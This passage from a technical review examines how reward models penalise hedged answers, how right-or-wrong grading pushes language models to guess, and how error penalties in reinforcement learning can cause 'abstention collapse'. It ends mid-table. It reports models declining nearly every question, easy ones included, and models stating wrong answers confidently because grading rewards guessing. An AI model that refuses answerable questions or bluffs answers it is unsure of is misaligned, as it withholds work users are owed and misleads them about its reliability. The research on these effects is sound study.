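Fein and colleagues also tried a correction that requires no retraining. They computed the average difference between a reward model's internal activations for hedged and unhedged versions of the same answers, then removed that component from the activations before the model produced its score. The correction reduced the bias in all five models. The corrected models still gave plain versions the higher score on questions where they had originally ranked the answers correctly, but now favoured hedged versions where they had ranked them wrongly. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

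The same method worked less reliably on explicit labels of low, medium or high confidence. The researchers measured the correlation between the confidence label a reward model scored highest and whether that model had identified the right answer. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which had the highest correlation before correction, it cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while a half-strength version left it at 0.35. Developers would have to tune the strength for each reward model, because too much correction would remove useful information about confidence along with the bias.

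### From raters to trained models

Researchers have measured some steps and assumed others in one possible explanation that connects these findings: raters mark down hedges, reward models learn to do the same, and policies trained on those reward models become overconfident.

Studies have measured a small bias against hedged answers in preference labels, but they have not established its cause, because hedged answers may also have been worse answers. The claim that reward models learn to penalise hedging from these labels is mostly an assumption. None of these studies trained a second reward model on labels without the bias to see whether the penalty disappeared. Leng and colleagues also note that the training data for reward models generally lack stated confidence scores. A reward model's tendency to favour a confidence score of 9 over a 2 therefore probably comes from somewhere else, perhaps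 from hedged prose in the labelled data or from pretraining.

The evidence is strongest for the step from reward model to policy. Leng and colleagues trained two versions of the same policy on the same prompts, a fraction of which asked for a confidence score. The versions differed only in the reward model. One used an ordinary reward model, and the other used the same model after further training to favour high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. The table shows results for two policies on SciQ, which contains science exam questions, and TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The last column gives the probability that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.50 is no better than chance.

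| Policy and test | Expected calibration error, ordinary → adjusted reward model | Chance that a right answer has the higher confidence, ordinary → adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, SciQ | 0.096 → 0.027 | 0.50 → 0.61 |
| Llama3-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.548 → 0.399 | 0.52 → 0.58 |
| Mistral-7B, SciQ | 0.112 → 0.011 | 0.54 → 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.323 → 0.245 | 0.57 → 0.56 |

When the policies answered without written reasoning, calibration error fell for both on all six tests. But on five of the tests, Mistral-7B became slightly worse at giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. It seems to have shifted its stated confidence closer to its average accuracy without getting better at identifying its wrong answers. Llama3-8B improved on both measures on five of the six tests.

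The same experiments suggest that the bias harms calibration most when the reward model scores answers that include a confidence statement. Leng and colleagues also trained Llama3-8B with the ordinary reward model and no requests for confidence. Its calibration error in direct answers fell on four of the six tests compared with the model before preference training. When training included the requests, the error rose on five of the six.

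Comparisons of finished models also suggest that human raters reward confidence, but they are harder to interpret because the models differed in more than their preference labels. Zhou and colleagues found that the base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 used more hedges than confident phrases, while the versions trained on human feedback used more confident phrases than hedges. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality, and they call this evidence preliminary. No one has yet traced this preference from human raters to a trained policy, so its effect on models' assertiveness is plausible but untested.

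### When raters are right to penalise hedging

Raters are right to give some hedging a low score. Ouyang and colleagues list long, hedging answers to simple questions among InstructGPT's faults. In an example from Hosking and colleagues, a user asks Llama 2 13B Chat how to make sloe gin, a liqueur made from little more than gin, sugar and berries. The model warns about legality and toxic ingredients and recommends unnamed alternatives.

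Hedging can also signal that an answer is more likely to be wrong. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models multiple-choice questions with four options, confident answers were right 53% of the time and hedged ones 32%. A rater who can't check the facts might reasonably treat a hedge as a bad sign. But this gap may not apply to preference labels, which compare two answers to the same question, because the models may have hedged on the harder questions. In the tone experiment, where the caution came from an instruction rather than doubt about the answer, the cautious texts contained fewer errors.

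Hedges are valuable when they track errors. Zhou and colleagues had people play a trivia game in which they could rely on a model's answer or look it up. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. When the model hedged only its wrong answers, players made the right decision 97% of the time. Another group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. They averaged 76% in those rounds and only 86% in the remaining 30, even though the model made no more confident errors. Plain statements carry a similar risk. In a separate test, people relied on them nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openly confident ones.

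The case for penalising hedges therefore applies to right answers that need no qualification. It doesn't justify scoring a plain wrong answer above a hedged version of the same answer, as the five reward models did. It is less clear whether human raters make that mistake, because the counts from preference data don't show whether the hedged answers were right. Researchers could test this by showing raters the same right and wrong answers with and without a hedge.

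### What explicit instructions change

Giving raters written priorities should reduce the influence of tone on their choices, but developers have not always trained on the priorities they care about most. For InstructGPT's training labels, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first, even for potentially harmful requests. In the final evaluation, it prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness, which it describes as "what we really care about". Ouyang and colleagues explain that ordering the priorities differently in training would have required difficult design decisions, which they left to future work.

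InstructGPT still became more truthful by some measures. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, it made up information in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Raters can check these answers against the text, so even raters told to put helpfulness first are most likely to catch errors on such tasks. However, InstructGPT also learned from example answers, so the improvement may not be due to the raters' labels alone. OpenAI also didn't report a version trained with truthfulness first, so the effect of ranking helpfulness above truthfulness is unknown.

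Coyne objects that a rater told to look for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answers could take this to mean applying company policy, personal judgement or the standards of the wider community. He suggests that this ambiguity may partly explain why raters often disagree.

Meta separated the criteria further. In *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), raters wrote a prompt, compared two answers and recorded how much better the preferred one was, using one set of guidelines for helpfulness and another for safety. For safety comparisons, they also recorded whether each answer was safe. Only the preferred answer was safe in 18% of the pairs, both were safe in 47%, and neither was in 35%. The team excluded every pair in which a rater had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, so a written rule overrode the raters on that point.

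Meta then trained a separate reward model for each quality. The helpfulness model correctly predicted 63.2% of new helpfulness comparisons, while the safety model predicted only 56.2%. The two were much closer on safety comparisons, at 62.8% for the helpfulness model and 64.5% for the safety model. Touvron and colleagues suggest that tension between the two goals would confuse a single model. But the two models also had different training data. The helpfulness model's mix included a sizeable share of other data, including safety comparisons, while helpfulness data made up only 10% of the safety model's mix. The figures don't include a single model trained on everything, so they don't show how much training separate models helped.

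Meta did not collect a third set of comparisons for truthfulness, so a confident error in a harmless answer could affect the labels only as much as raters counted it against helpfulness.

### The case for labelling one quality at a time

Separate labels would let developers decide for themselves how much weight to give a factual error. They would also let developers choose different raters for different qualities, which is Coyne's main argument. He distinguishes three roles for raters: applying the designers' own standards, providing evidence about facts or community views, and making decisions on the public's behalf. He would have raters follow the designers on a model's tone. For a medication dose, he would pick people who know about medication, and for offensiveness, a representative sample of the community.

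A single pool of raters can't serve all these purposes well. When OpenAI screened raters for InstructGPT, it marked down applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. That makes sense if raters are supposed to stand in for the researchers, but it would be a poor way to find out what the public considers offensive.

Labelling qualities separately has limits, however. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, tone misled crowdworkers even though they were asked specifically about factual errors. A separate label solves the problem of a rater who notices an error but gives it too little weight. Raters can still miss errors, so factual labels also need sources or expert raters. Someone also has to decide how much each quality counts when the qualities conflict. Coyne acknowledges this and points out that an overall label only hides the decision.

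### Labels that express no stable preference

Even a clear question can produce an arbitrary label if the rater has no settled view. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such labels in two datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale. People rated model answers in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms. When the same person rated two near-identical items, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person saw the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

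In PRISM, 44 of the large discrepancies involved exactly the same exchange. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of them and had made one up on the spot in 14. The team had already selected these discrepancies, so the figures don't show that most preference labels are meaningless. The classification also relied partly on content. The team treated inconsistent ratings of greetings as evidence of no preference, because a greeting gives people little to have a preference about.

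In PluriHarms, such noise did not cancel out over many raters. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They did not test whether removing these raters leads to a better reward model. Inattention is another possible explanation for the inconsistencies, although they persisted among raters who had passed attention checks.

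Both datasets use numerical ratings, and choosing between two concrete answers may be easier than rating each one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. The choice is harder when two fluent answers differ only in a date. Raters who don't know the date and can't look it up must still choose, and the results on tone suggest that they will usually pick the more assertive answer.

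## What must "I don't know" be worth for a model to abstain?

Developers can keep raters' preference for assertive answers out of the reward by grading against an answer key. But the usual marking scheme gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so a model trained this way may still learn to guess. Whether abstaining ever earns more reward than guessing depends on how its score compares with the scores for right and wrong answers.

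### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, made the best-known case that models guess because developers reward guessing. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The argument has four premises:

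1. Every model faces some questions whose answers it doesn't know.
2. Most tests mark each answer right or wrong and give an abstention zero.
3. Under that marking, a guess never scores below an abstention, and on average it scores higher.
4. Developers choose training methods and finished models partly by their test scores.

It follows that development favours models that guess.

The premise about gaps in knowledge rests on a theorem about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get roughly 20% or more of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. To support the premise about marking, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks. Only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

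A model that guesses a stranger's birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while a model that abstains has none. The proof that guessing scores better on average assumes that the question has an answer the grader would accept. If there is no such answer, guessing and abstaining both score zero.

Kalai and colleagues show how test scores could mislead a developer, though how much scores shape development is harder to establish. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got 20.6% of questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest, so o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy. When the researchers told both models that only right answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini started guessing too and got slightly more right than o4-mini, 21.8% to 20.2%.

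They also had four larger models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this cut accuracy from 49% to 42% but raised the net score, which subtracts one point per error, from 0.05 to 0.28. Accuracy also fell and the net score rose for the other three models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have discarded the technique.

Reinforcement learning against an answer key can favor guessing over abstaining even without the premise about test scores. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", earns 0. In a GRPO group with one lucky guess and several abstentions, the guess gets a positive advantage and the abstentions get negative ones. If no guess is right, every response earns 0, so the abstentions gain no advantage over the wrong guesses.

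### The answering threshold

To make abstention pay, a developer has to reward it more than a wrong answer. Let a right answer earn $a$, an abstention $b$ and a wrong answer $c$, with $a$ greater than $c$. A model whose answer has probability $q$ of being right expects $qa + (1-q)c$ from answering. Answering pays when this exceeds $b$:

$$q\,a + (1-q)\,c > b \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{b-c}{a-c}$$

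The fraction on the right is the answering threshold. The table gives this threshold for four sets of rewards and shows what an ideal model would do with four questions where its chances of answering correctly are 90%, 70%, 55% and 30%.

| Reward for right, abstaining, wrong | Answering threshold | Right answers needed to offset one wrong answer | Questions worth answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | All four |
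| 1, 0, −1 | 0.50 | 1 | 90%, 70%, 55% |
| 2, 1, −1 | 0.67 | 2 | 90%, 70% |
| 1, 0, −4.5 | 0.82 | 4.5 | 90% |

The confidence threshold for answering depends only on the relative sizes of the gaps between the rewards. Subtracting 1 from rewards of 2 for a correct answer, 1 for abstaining and −1 for an error gives 1, 0 and −2, which produce the same threshold. GRPO also computes the same advantages from both sets, because it subtracts the group's mean reward. Giving credit for abstaining and penalizing errors can therefore create the same incentive. Kalai and colleagues point out that deducting 3 points for an error is equivalent to giving 75% credit for an abstention.

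Researchers often call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow's 1970 work on recognition systems that can reject an input. The last row of the table comes from *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), in which Che, Yuan and colleagues accept the rule for a rational agent but prove that training can miss the threshold under some conditions.

### Pricing errors against silence

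The third column of the table, $(b-c)/(a-b)$, is the reward a model loses by answering wrongly rather than abstaining, divided by the reward it gains by answering correctly rather than abstaining. A developer who chooses 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −4.5 for a wrong answer has decided that one wrong answer does as much harm as 4.5 right answers do good.

Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. This ranking doesn't determine how confident a model must be before answering is worth more than abstaining, because rewards that follow it can put that threshold anywhere between 0 and 1.

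The right penalty for a wrong answer also depends on the subject. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, suggest a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which gives confidence thresholds for answering of 0.50 and 0.99. A developer who uses one penalty for all training questions treats an error about an acronym as seriously as an error about a drug dose.

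*TIAR* objects to fixed rewards for a different reason, that +1, 0 and −1 treat all questions as equally difficult. This seems mistaken, because although the threshold is the same for every question, $q$ is lower on harder ones, so an ideal model is more likely to abstain on them. A better reason to vary the rewards is that some errors do more harm than others.

The formula also assumes that the model can tell which of its answers are likely to be right. If it can't, it has to give every answer the same chance of being right, so its best policy is to answer everything when its average accuracy is above the threshold and nothing when it is below.

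### Stating the penalty in the prompt

The easiest way to apply a threshold is to tell the model what it is. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" tests, in which each question comes with its marking scheme. They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception. But the models still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

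Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 models on grade-school maths, medicine and graduate-level science, and found a much weaker response. With stated penalties of up to 100, the models typically abstained on under 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. The choice of questions may explain part of the difference, since SimpleQA covers obscure facts, which a model can more easily recognise as unfamiliar. Both groups tested models that have since been replaced.

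Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold. A model therefore also needs a sensible default, which has to come from training.

### Changing the training questions

If right-or-wrong rewards favour guessing, ordinary reinforcement learning should make a model abstain less often than before. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this by training four small models on about 40,000 competition maths problems. A right answer earned 1 and anything else earned 0, although every prompt invited the model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

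The researchers then tested the models on UMWP, a set of maths word problems that have no answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of these problems before training and 8% afterwards. Any answer to such a problem is wrong, so the model's error rate rose from about 70% to 92%. The other three models also abstained less after training.

In another set of runs, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, on which only abstaining earned the point. The AI model o3-mini wrote these by altering existing problems. For example, it removed the starting value from a problem about consecutive integers. The table compares the models after ordinary training and after training that included the unanswerable problems. SelfAware contains unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, and GSM8K contains answerable grade-school maths problems.

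| Model | Abstention on UMWP | Abstention on SelfAware | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |

Three of the models learned to abstain and lost only a little accuracy. The smallest model hardly changed on UMWP, and needed a mix with 30% unanswerable problems before it abstained reliably. Accuracy fell further on some harder tests, by 7 to 10 points for the three Qwen models on a set of 40 competition problems. These figures don't separate wrong answers from needless abstentions. Some needless abstention would be unsurprising, because a manual check found that about 13% of o3-mini's alterations failed to make a problem properly unanswerable.

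The marks for answerable problems stayed the same, so these runs show the effect of the training questions. Suppose a model thinks a problem is unanswerable with probability $u$, and that it would solve the problem with probability $q$ if an answer exists. Abstaining scores $u$ on average and answering scores $(1-u)q$. A model that can solve half of the answerable problems should therefore abstain once $u$ exceeds one third. But when a problem clearly has an answer, $u$ is close to zero, so guessing still has the higher expected score, however hard the problem is.

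This training therefore rewards a model for spotting defective questions, but not for admitting that it doesn't know the answer to a sound one. The SelfAware results don't show how the models would handle an ordinary fact that they had never learned, because nobody could answer the SelfAware questions. Shi and colleagues nevertheless interpret the results as evidence that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge.

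### Changing the reward

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved web pages. An AI grader compared each answer with a reference answer. Every reinforcement learning run used the same training questions and gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and only the reward for abstaining varied. The comparisons included the untrained model and two models trained by imitation, one of which was given "I don't know" as the target answer wherever the original model had failed in all 256 attempts.

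| Training | Answering threshold | Answer rate | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.3% | 48.8% | 43.5% |
| Imitating reference answers | – | 100% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Imitation with "I don't know" | – | 81.5% | 48.4% | 33.1% |
| Abstaining earns −1 | 0 | 99.8% | 60.3% | 39.5% |
| Abstaining earns −0.5 | 0.25 | 84.6% | 57.7% | 26.9% |
| Abstaining earns 0 | 0.50 | 76.0% | 56.6% | 19.4% |
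| Abstaining earns +0.5 | 0.75 | 66.3% | 50.5% | 15.8% |

The answer rate falls steadily as the threshold rises. Raising the reward for abstaining from −1 to 0 cut the share of wrong answers from 39.5% to 19.4% and lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. On net, only about one in six of the extra abstentions replaced a right answer, well below the one half that the threshold would allow.

Giving up some right answers to avoid wrong ones is less attractive when a model knows little. Without retrieved pages, the same change cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's wrong answers from 70.6% to 12.9% and its right answers from 28.6% to 18.6%, averaged over four tests. The model then answered less than a third of the questions.

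Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance. But their main metric is right answers minus wrong answers, which is what a model is trained to maximise when it gets +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the metric gave half a point for each abstention, the model trained with +0.5 for abstaining would come first, with about 52 points against 49. The experiment shows that the reward controls how often the model answers, but not how often it should answer, because that depends on how harmful errors are.

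The $q$ in the formula is the probability that the *grader* accepts the answer, which can be lower than the probability that the answer is right. When Wei and colleagues replaced the AI grader with a simple rule-based one, the trained model abstained on almost everything. One likely reason is that the simple grader rejected right answers with unexpected wording, which would have lowered the average reward for answering.

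When the penalty for errors is higher, a model gives up more right answers. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on difficult maths problems with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer that they varied between runs. Without a penalty, the model answered nearly every problem and got 11.4% wrong. A penalty of 1 reduced errors to 6.25% and lowered accuracy by only about one point. A penalty of 10 reduced errors to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems and its accuracy fell from about 89% to 63%. It lost roughly three right answers for each error it avoided, which is worthwhile if an error is ten times as bad as a right answer is good, but not if the two matter equally. The researchers chose each model's best checkpoint on the same problems they report, so the results may slightly overstate performance.

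*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the abstention reward for two small models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical entrance exam questions, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. Right answers earned +1 and wrong answers earned −1 throughout.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering threshold | Granite-3.3-2B: right, wrong, abstained | Qwen-3-4B: right, wrong, abstained |
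|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49%, 51%, 0% | 61%, 39%, 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46%, 46%, 7% | 60%, 33%, 7% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 15%, 6%, 78% | 56%, 27%, 16% |
| +0.3 | 0.65 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 48%, 10%, 41% |

With a reward of −0.5, neither model abstained. The formula predicts this, because the threshold at that reward is 25% and even a blind guess among four options is right that often. A reward of 0 affected the two models very differently. Before training, Granite got 45% of the questions right and Qwen 65%, so the threshold of 50% was above Granite's average accuracy and below Qwen's.

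Granite's total abstention at +0.3 is harder to justify. At a reward of 0, it still answered about a fifth of the questions and got 71% of those right, which is above the new threshold of 0.65. An ideal model would have kept answering them. The test set had only about 100 questions, so this comparison rests on about 21 answers.

The abstention reward also had no effect where the model almost never abstained before training. On open-ended maths problems, Granite's abstention rate was 0.03% at the start and zero after training with an abstention reward of −0.25. When Jha and colleagues first trained it to imitate "I don't know" responses to problems it had got wrong, the same reward led it to abstain on 81% of problems.

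Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, used the formula to predict where a model would switch from answering to abstaining. Their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, got 70.1% of its attempted answers right on GSM8K's training problems. If it treated all problems alike, it should stop answering when the penalty for an error exceeds 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. In three runs with penalties below that point, the model abstained on 1% to 3% of the test problems. In one run with a penalty 25% above it, the model still answered 94%, because its accuracy rose during training past the level that the higher penalty required. With a penalty four times the predicted value, the model ended both runs abstaining on at least 99% of the problems, including every one it had solved eight times out of eight before training.

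## Why can penalising errors teach a model to stop answering?

The threshold formula describes the best policy under a given set of rewards, but training may not find that policy. Bottman and Oblomkov's model, for example, ended up abstaining even on problems it could reliably solve. A rational agent considers each question separately and answers when its chance of being right is high enough. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts parameters that affect the model's responses to every question, so a penalty for errors on hard questions can also make the model abstain on easy ones. In the extreme case, called abstention collapse, the model declines to answer almost every question.

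### How errors on hard questions reduce answers to easy ones

Che and colleagues analyse a simplified model that first chooses whether to answer and then what to say. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-\lambda$. If the model has probability $q$ of being right, answering earns $m = q - (1-q)\lambda$ on average.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4.5 and abstaining earns 0. The model should then answer only when it has more than about an 82% chance of being right. It has a 25% chance on each of four hard questions and a 95% chance on one easy question, so answering a hard question earns −3.125 on average and answering the easy one earns 0.725. The best policy is to answer only the easy question. But answering all five earns an average of −2.36 per question, so if a parameter controls the model's general willingness to answer, training lowers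 it and makes the model less likely to answer the easy question too.

Training could later undo this damage, because the easy question is still worth answering. However, the signal that would undo it fades. Let the model answer with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-v})$, where $v$ is an internal score that started at $v_0$, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the KL penalty. The push on $v$ from one question is

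$$p(1-p)\,\bigl[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\bigr]$$

Inside the brackets, $m$ is the effect of the reward, and the other term is the KL penalty's pull back towards the starting model. The factor $p(1-p)$ multiplies both, and it falls from 0.25 when the model answers half the time to about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 attempts. A model that almost never tries the easy question therefore almost never gets the point for it, and the KL penalty barely pulls it back.

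The KL penalty for total abstention is also small. If the starting model answers 88% of the time, the penalty for never answering is $\beta \ln(1/0.12)$, or about $2.12\beta$ per question. With $\beta = 0.05$, at the top of the usual range, this is 0.11, while never answering would avoid an average loss of about 2.07 in the example above. A KL penalty computed in the opposite direction would grow without limit as the answer rate approached zero, but developers don't normally use it.

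During a collapse, the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero. On a training curve, this looks like improvement.

### When the proof applies

In this analysis, a model collapses only if three conditions hold: answering everything loses reward on average, all questions share a decision mechanism with limited ability to separate them, and the model samples abstentions during training. If each question had its own score $v$, for instance, the second condition would fail, and a weak KL penalty would let nearly every score settle on the correct side of the threshold.

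In the simplified model, $v$ is a shared constant plus a multiple of a confidence signal that lies between 0 and 1. Once the constant has fallen to −10, the multiplier must exceed 10 before the model answers any question more than half the time. The multiplier grows only with the logarithm of training time, so the model can recover, but this may take far longer than a normal training run.

The proof also assumes small, continuous updates without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Che and colleagues extend parts of it to models that write whole responses, provided that separate parameters control the wording of answers and abstentions. An ordinary transformer uses the same parameters for both and has no separate constant for its willingness to answer, so this extension does not cover it. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether real language models collapse in this way.

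### Collapse in trained language models

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia questions with a penalty of 4.5 for wrong answers. On 80% of the questions, the starting model was right only 15% to 35% of the time, and on the other 20% it was right at least 90% of the time. Each response had to begin with one of two symbols, one for answering and one for abstaining, so the researchers could measure exactly how likely the model was to answer. They tracked this probability on 500 easy questions held out of training.

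In all three runs, the median probability of answering an easy question fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten updates, and it was still near zero after 8,000. The model was right 94% to 97% of the time when the researchers forced it to respond, so it had not forgotten the answers. In a control that removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, the median stayed at 1.000, which is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the collapse. At the end of the collapsed runs, the gradient from the reward was zero and the gradient from the KL penalty was almost zero.

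A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained only once and had mostly stopped answering by the tenth update. Its median answer probability stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 updates, then recovered to 1.0 before update 8,000. The mean recovered only to 0.65, so the model still abstained on a sizeable minority of easy questions.

The researchers designed the mix of questions so that answering all of them would lose reward. Both models come from the same family. The two-symbol choice is also simpler than ordinary abstention, where a model can say it doesn't know in many ways and at any point in a response. The researchers did not test freely worded abstentions.

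### How GRPO can erase the written penalty

The runs above did not use GRPO, which can add a separate problem. Suppose one of eight sampled responses gives an answer with reward $r$, and the other seven abstain with reward 0. The group's mean is $r/8$ and its standard deviation is $|r|\sqrt{7}/8$, so the answer's advantage is

$$\frac{r - r/8}{|r|\sqrt{7}/8} = \pm\sqrt{7} \approx \pm 2.65$$

The size of $r$ cancels out and only its sign remains. A wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the rubric deducts 1 point, 4.5 or 100. The answer's average advantage is $(2q-1)\sqrt{7}$, which is positive when $q$ is above one half. The learned threshold therefore moves to 50%, whatever penalty the developer set.

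With a penalty of 4.5, a model with a 70% chance of being right should abstain, but these groups push it to answer. A light penalty leads to the opposite mistake. With a penalty of one third, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above 25%, but these groups push a model with a 40% chance to abstain. The same happens when the rubric gives partial credit for abstentions instead of deducting points for errors.

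The size of the penalty still affects the advantages when a group contains both right and wrong answers. With one right answer, one wrong answer and six abstentions, a penalty of 1 gives the right answer an advantage of +2 and the wrong answer −2. A penalty of 4.5 changes these to +0.92 and −2.59. The size of the penalty therefore stops mattering mainly when the model answers less than about once per group.

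When the model has a 50% to 82% chance of answering a question correctly, an error penalty of 4.5 makes it answer less often while answers are common, but more often once they are rare. Che and colleagues calculate that the answer rate on these questions can settle near one answer per group, so the group size determines how often the model abstains. They also trained a four-parameter decision layer on top of a frozen language model. When answers were rare enough, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 had the same effect on this layer.

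Developers can keep the penalty as written by subtracting the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, but this doesn't prevent collapse. The 1.5B and 7B runs used an update of that kind and still collapsed. Discarding groups in which every response abstains, and sampling more until some groups contain an answer, doesn't help either, because each update has a larger effect but needs proportionally more samples.

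### Collapse with small penalties

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *KARL* that training collapsed early when the model abstained in ordinary words and the penalty for an error was only 1. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions from Natural Questions, with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Accuracy fell early in training at all three batch sizes they tried. With the smallest batch size, 64, the model soon abstained on every question, and learning stopped because every response in a group earned the same reward.

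Gao and colleagues blame groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, the most common type of mixed group that included abstentions. Abstaining always gets a positive advantage in these groups. That is appropriate for questions the model can't answer, and only becomes a problem if the tendency to abstain spreads to questions it can answer. A shared decision mechanism would explain this spread. The starting model also got 38.7% of questions right and 55.3% wrong, so answering everything lost reward on average, as the proof requires.

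An even smaller incentive caused a search agent, a model that looks for evidence in several steps before it answers, to collapse into abstaining. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for abstaining. Answering therefore had the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right was above 5%, yet Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 99.9% of the time after training. When trained with no credit for abstaining, it got 49% of the questions right.

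Zhang and colleagues attribute this to abstaining being easier than a long search. GRPO's normalisation probably contributed too, because in a group with four wrong answers and four abstentions, each abstention gets an advantage of +1 whether its reward is 0.05 or 0.9. The starting model also mattered. When the researchers first trained it to imitate 5,000 searches by a stronger model, it abstained only 24% of the time, even with a credit of 0.2.

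### Why fixed rewards often work

TruthRL and the fixed-reward baseline in *TIAR* both used rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and both reduced errors without collapsing into constant abstention. Che and colleagues point out that a penalty of 1 already sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, so losing the written penalty changes nothing. Collapse also requires that answering every question loses reward on average, which may not have been true of the training questions. TruthRL's Llama model, which could read retrieved web pages, started close to break-even.

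The proof's conditions don't predict every outcome. Without retrieved pages, TruthRL's Qwen model would have lost reward by answering everything, but it still answered some questions. Real transformers can apparently separate easy questions from hard ones better than the simplified mechanism does, at least in some runs.

More capable models should be safe from collapse at low penalties, but not necessarily at high ones. If Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answered every question it now declines on the revised AA-Omniscience test, its accuracy would be about 88%. That maximum is far above the 50% threshold for a penalty of 1 but below the 90% threshold for a penalty of 9.

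### Adapting the reward to the model's success rate

One way to avoid collapse is to reward abstention only on questions that the model tends to get wrong. Gao and colleagues judge this from the group of responses sampled for each question. If no response is right, abstaining earns +1 and a wrong answer earns −1. If at least one is right, both earn −1. In the first stage of training, half the questions use ordinary right-or-wrong rewards instead, so groups with only errors and abstentions on those questions have no effect on the model. In the second stage, all questions use the adaptive reward.

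Both kinds of reward are necessary in the first stage. With only right-or-wrong rewards, the model completely stopped abstaining, and the second stage couldn't restore abstention because it never appeared in the samples. With only adaptive rewards, the model answered 36.0% of questions correctly, compared with 42.7% for the full method.

Zhang and colleagues measure the model's success rate $s$ on each question before abstention training. The starting reward for abstaining is $1 - s^{\gamma}$, where the developer chooses $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. For a question with a 25% success rate, this reward is 0.75 at $\gamma = 1$ and about 0.24 at $\gamma = 0.2$. During training, the method lowers this reward when the model abstains more often than expected and raises it when the model abstains less often.

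The table compares these methods with fixed rewards. The search results are averages over three tests, and the adaptive search rows use $\gamma = 0.2$, the setting the researchers found best.

| Model and test | Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
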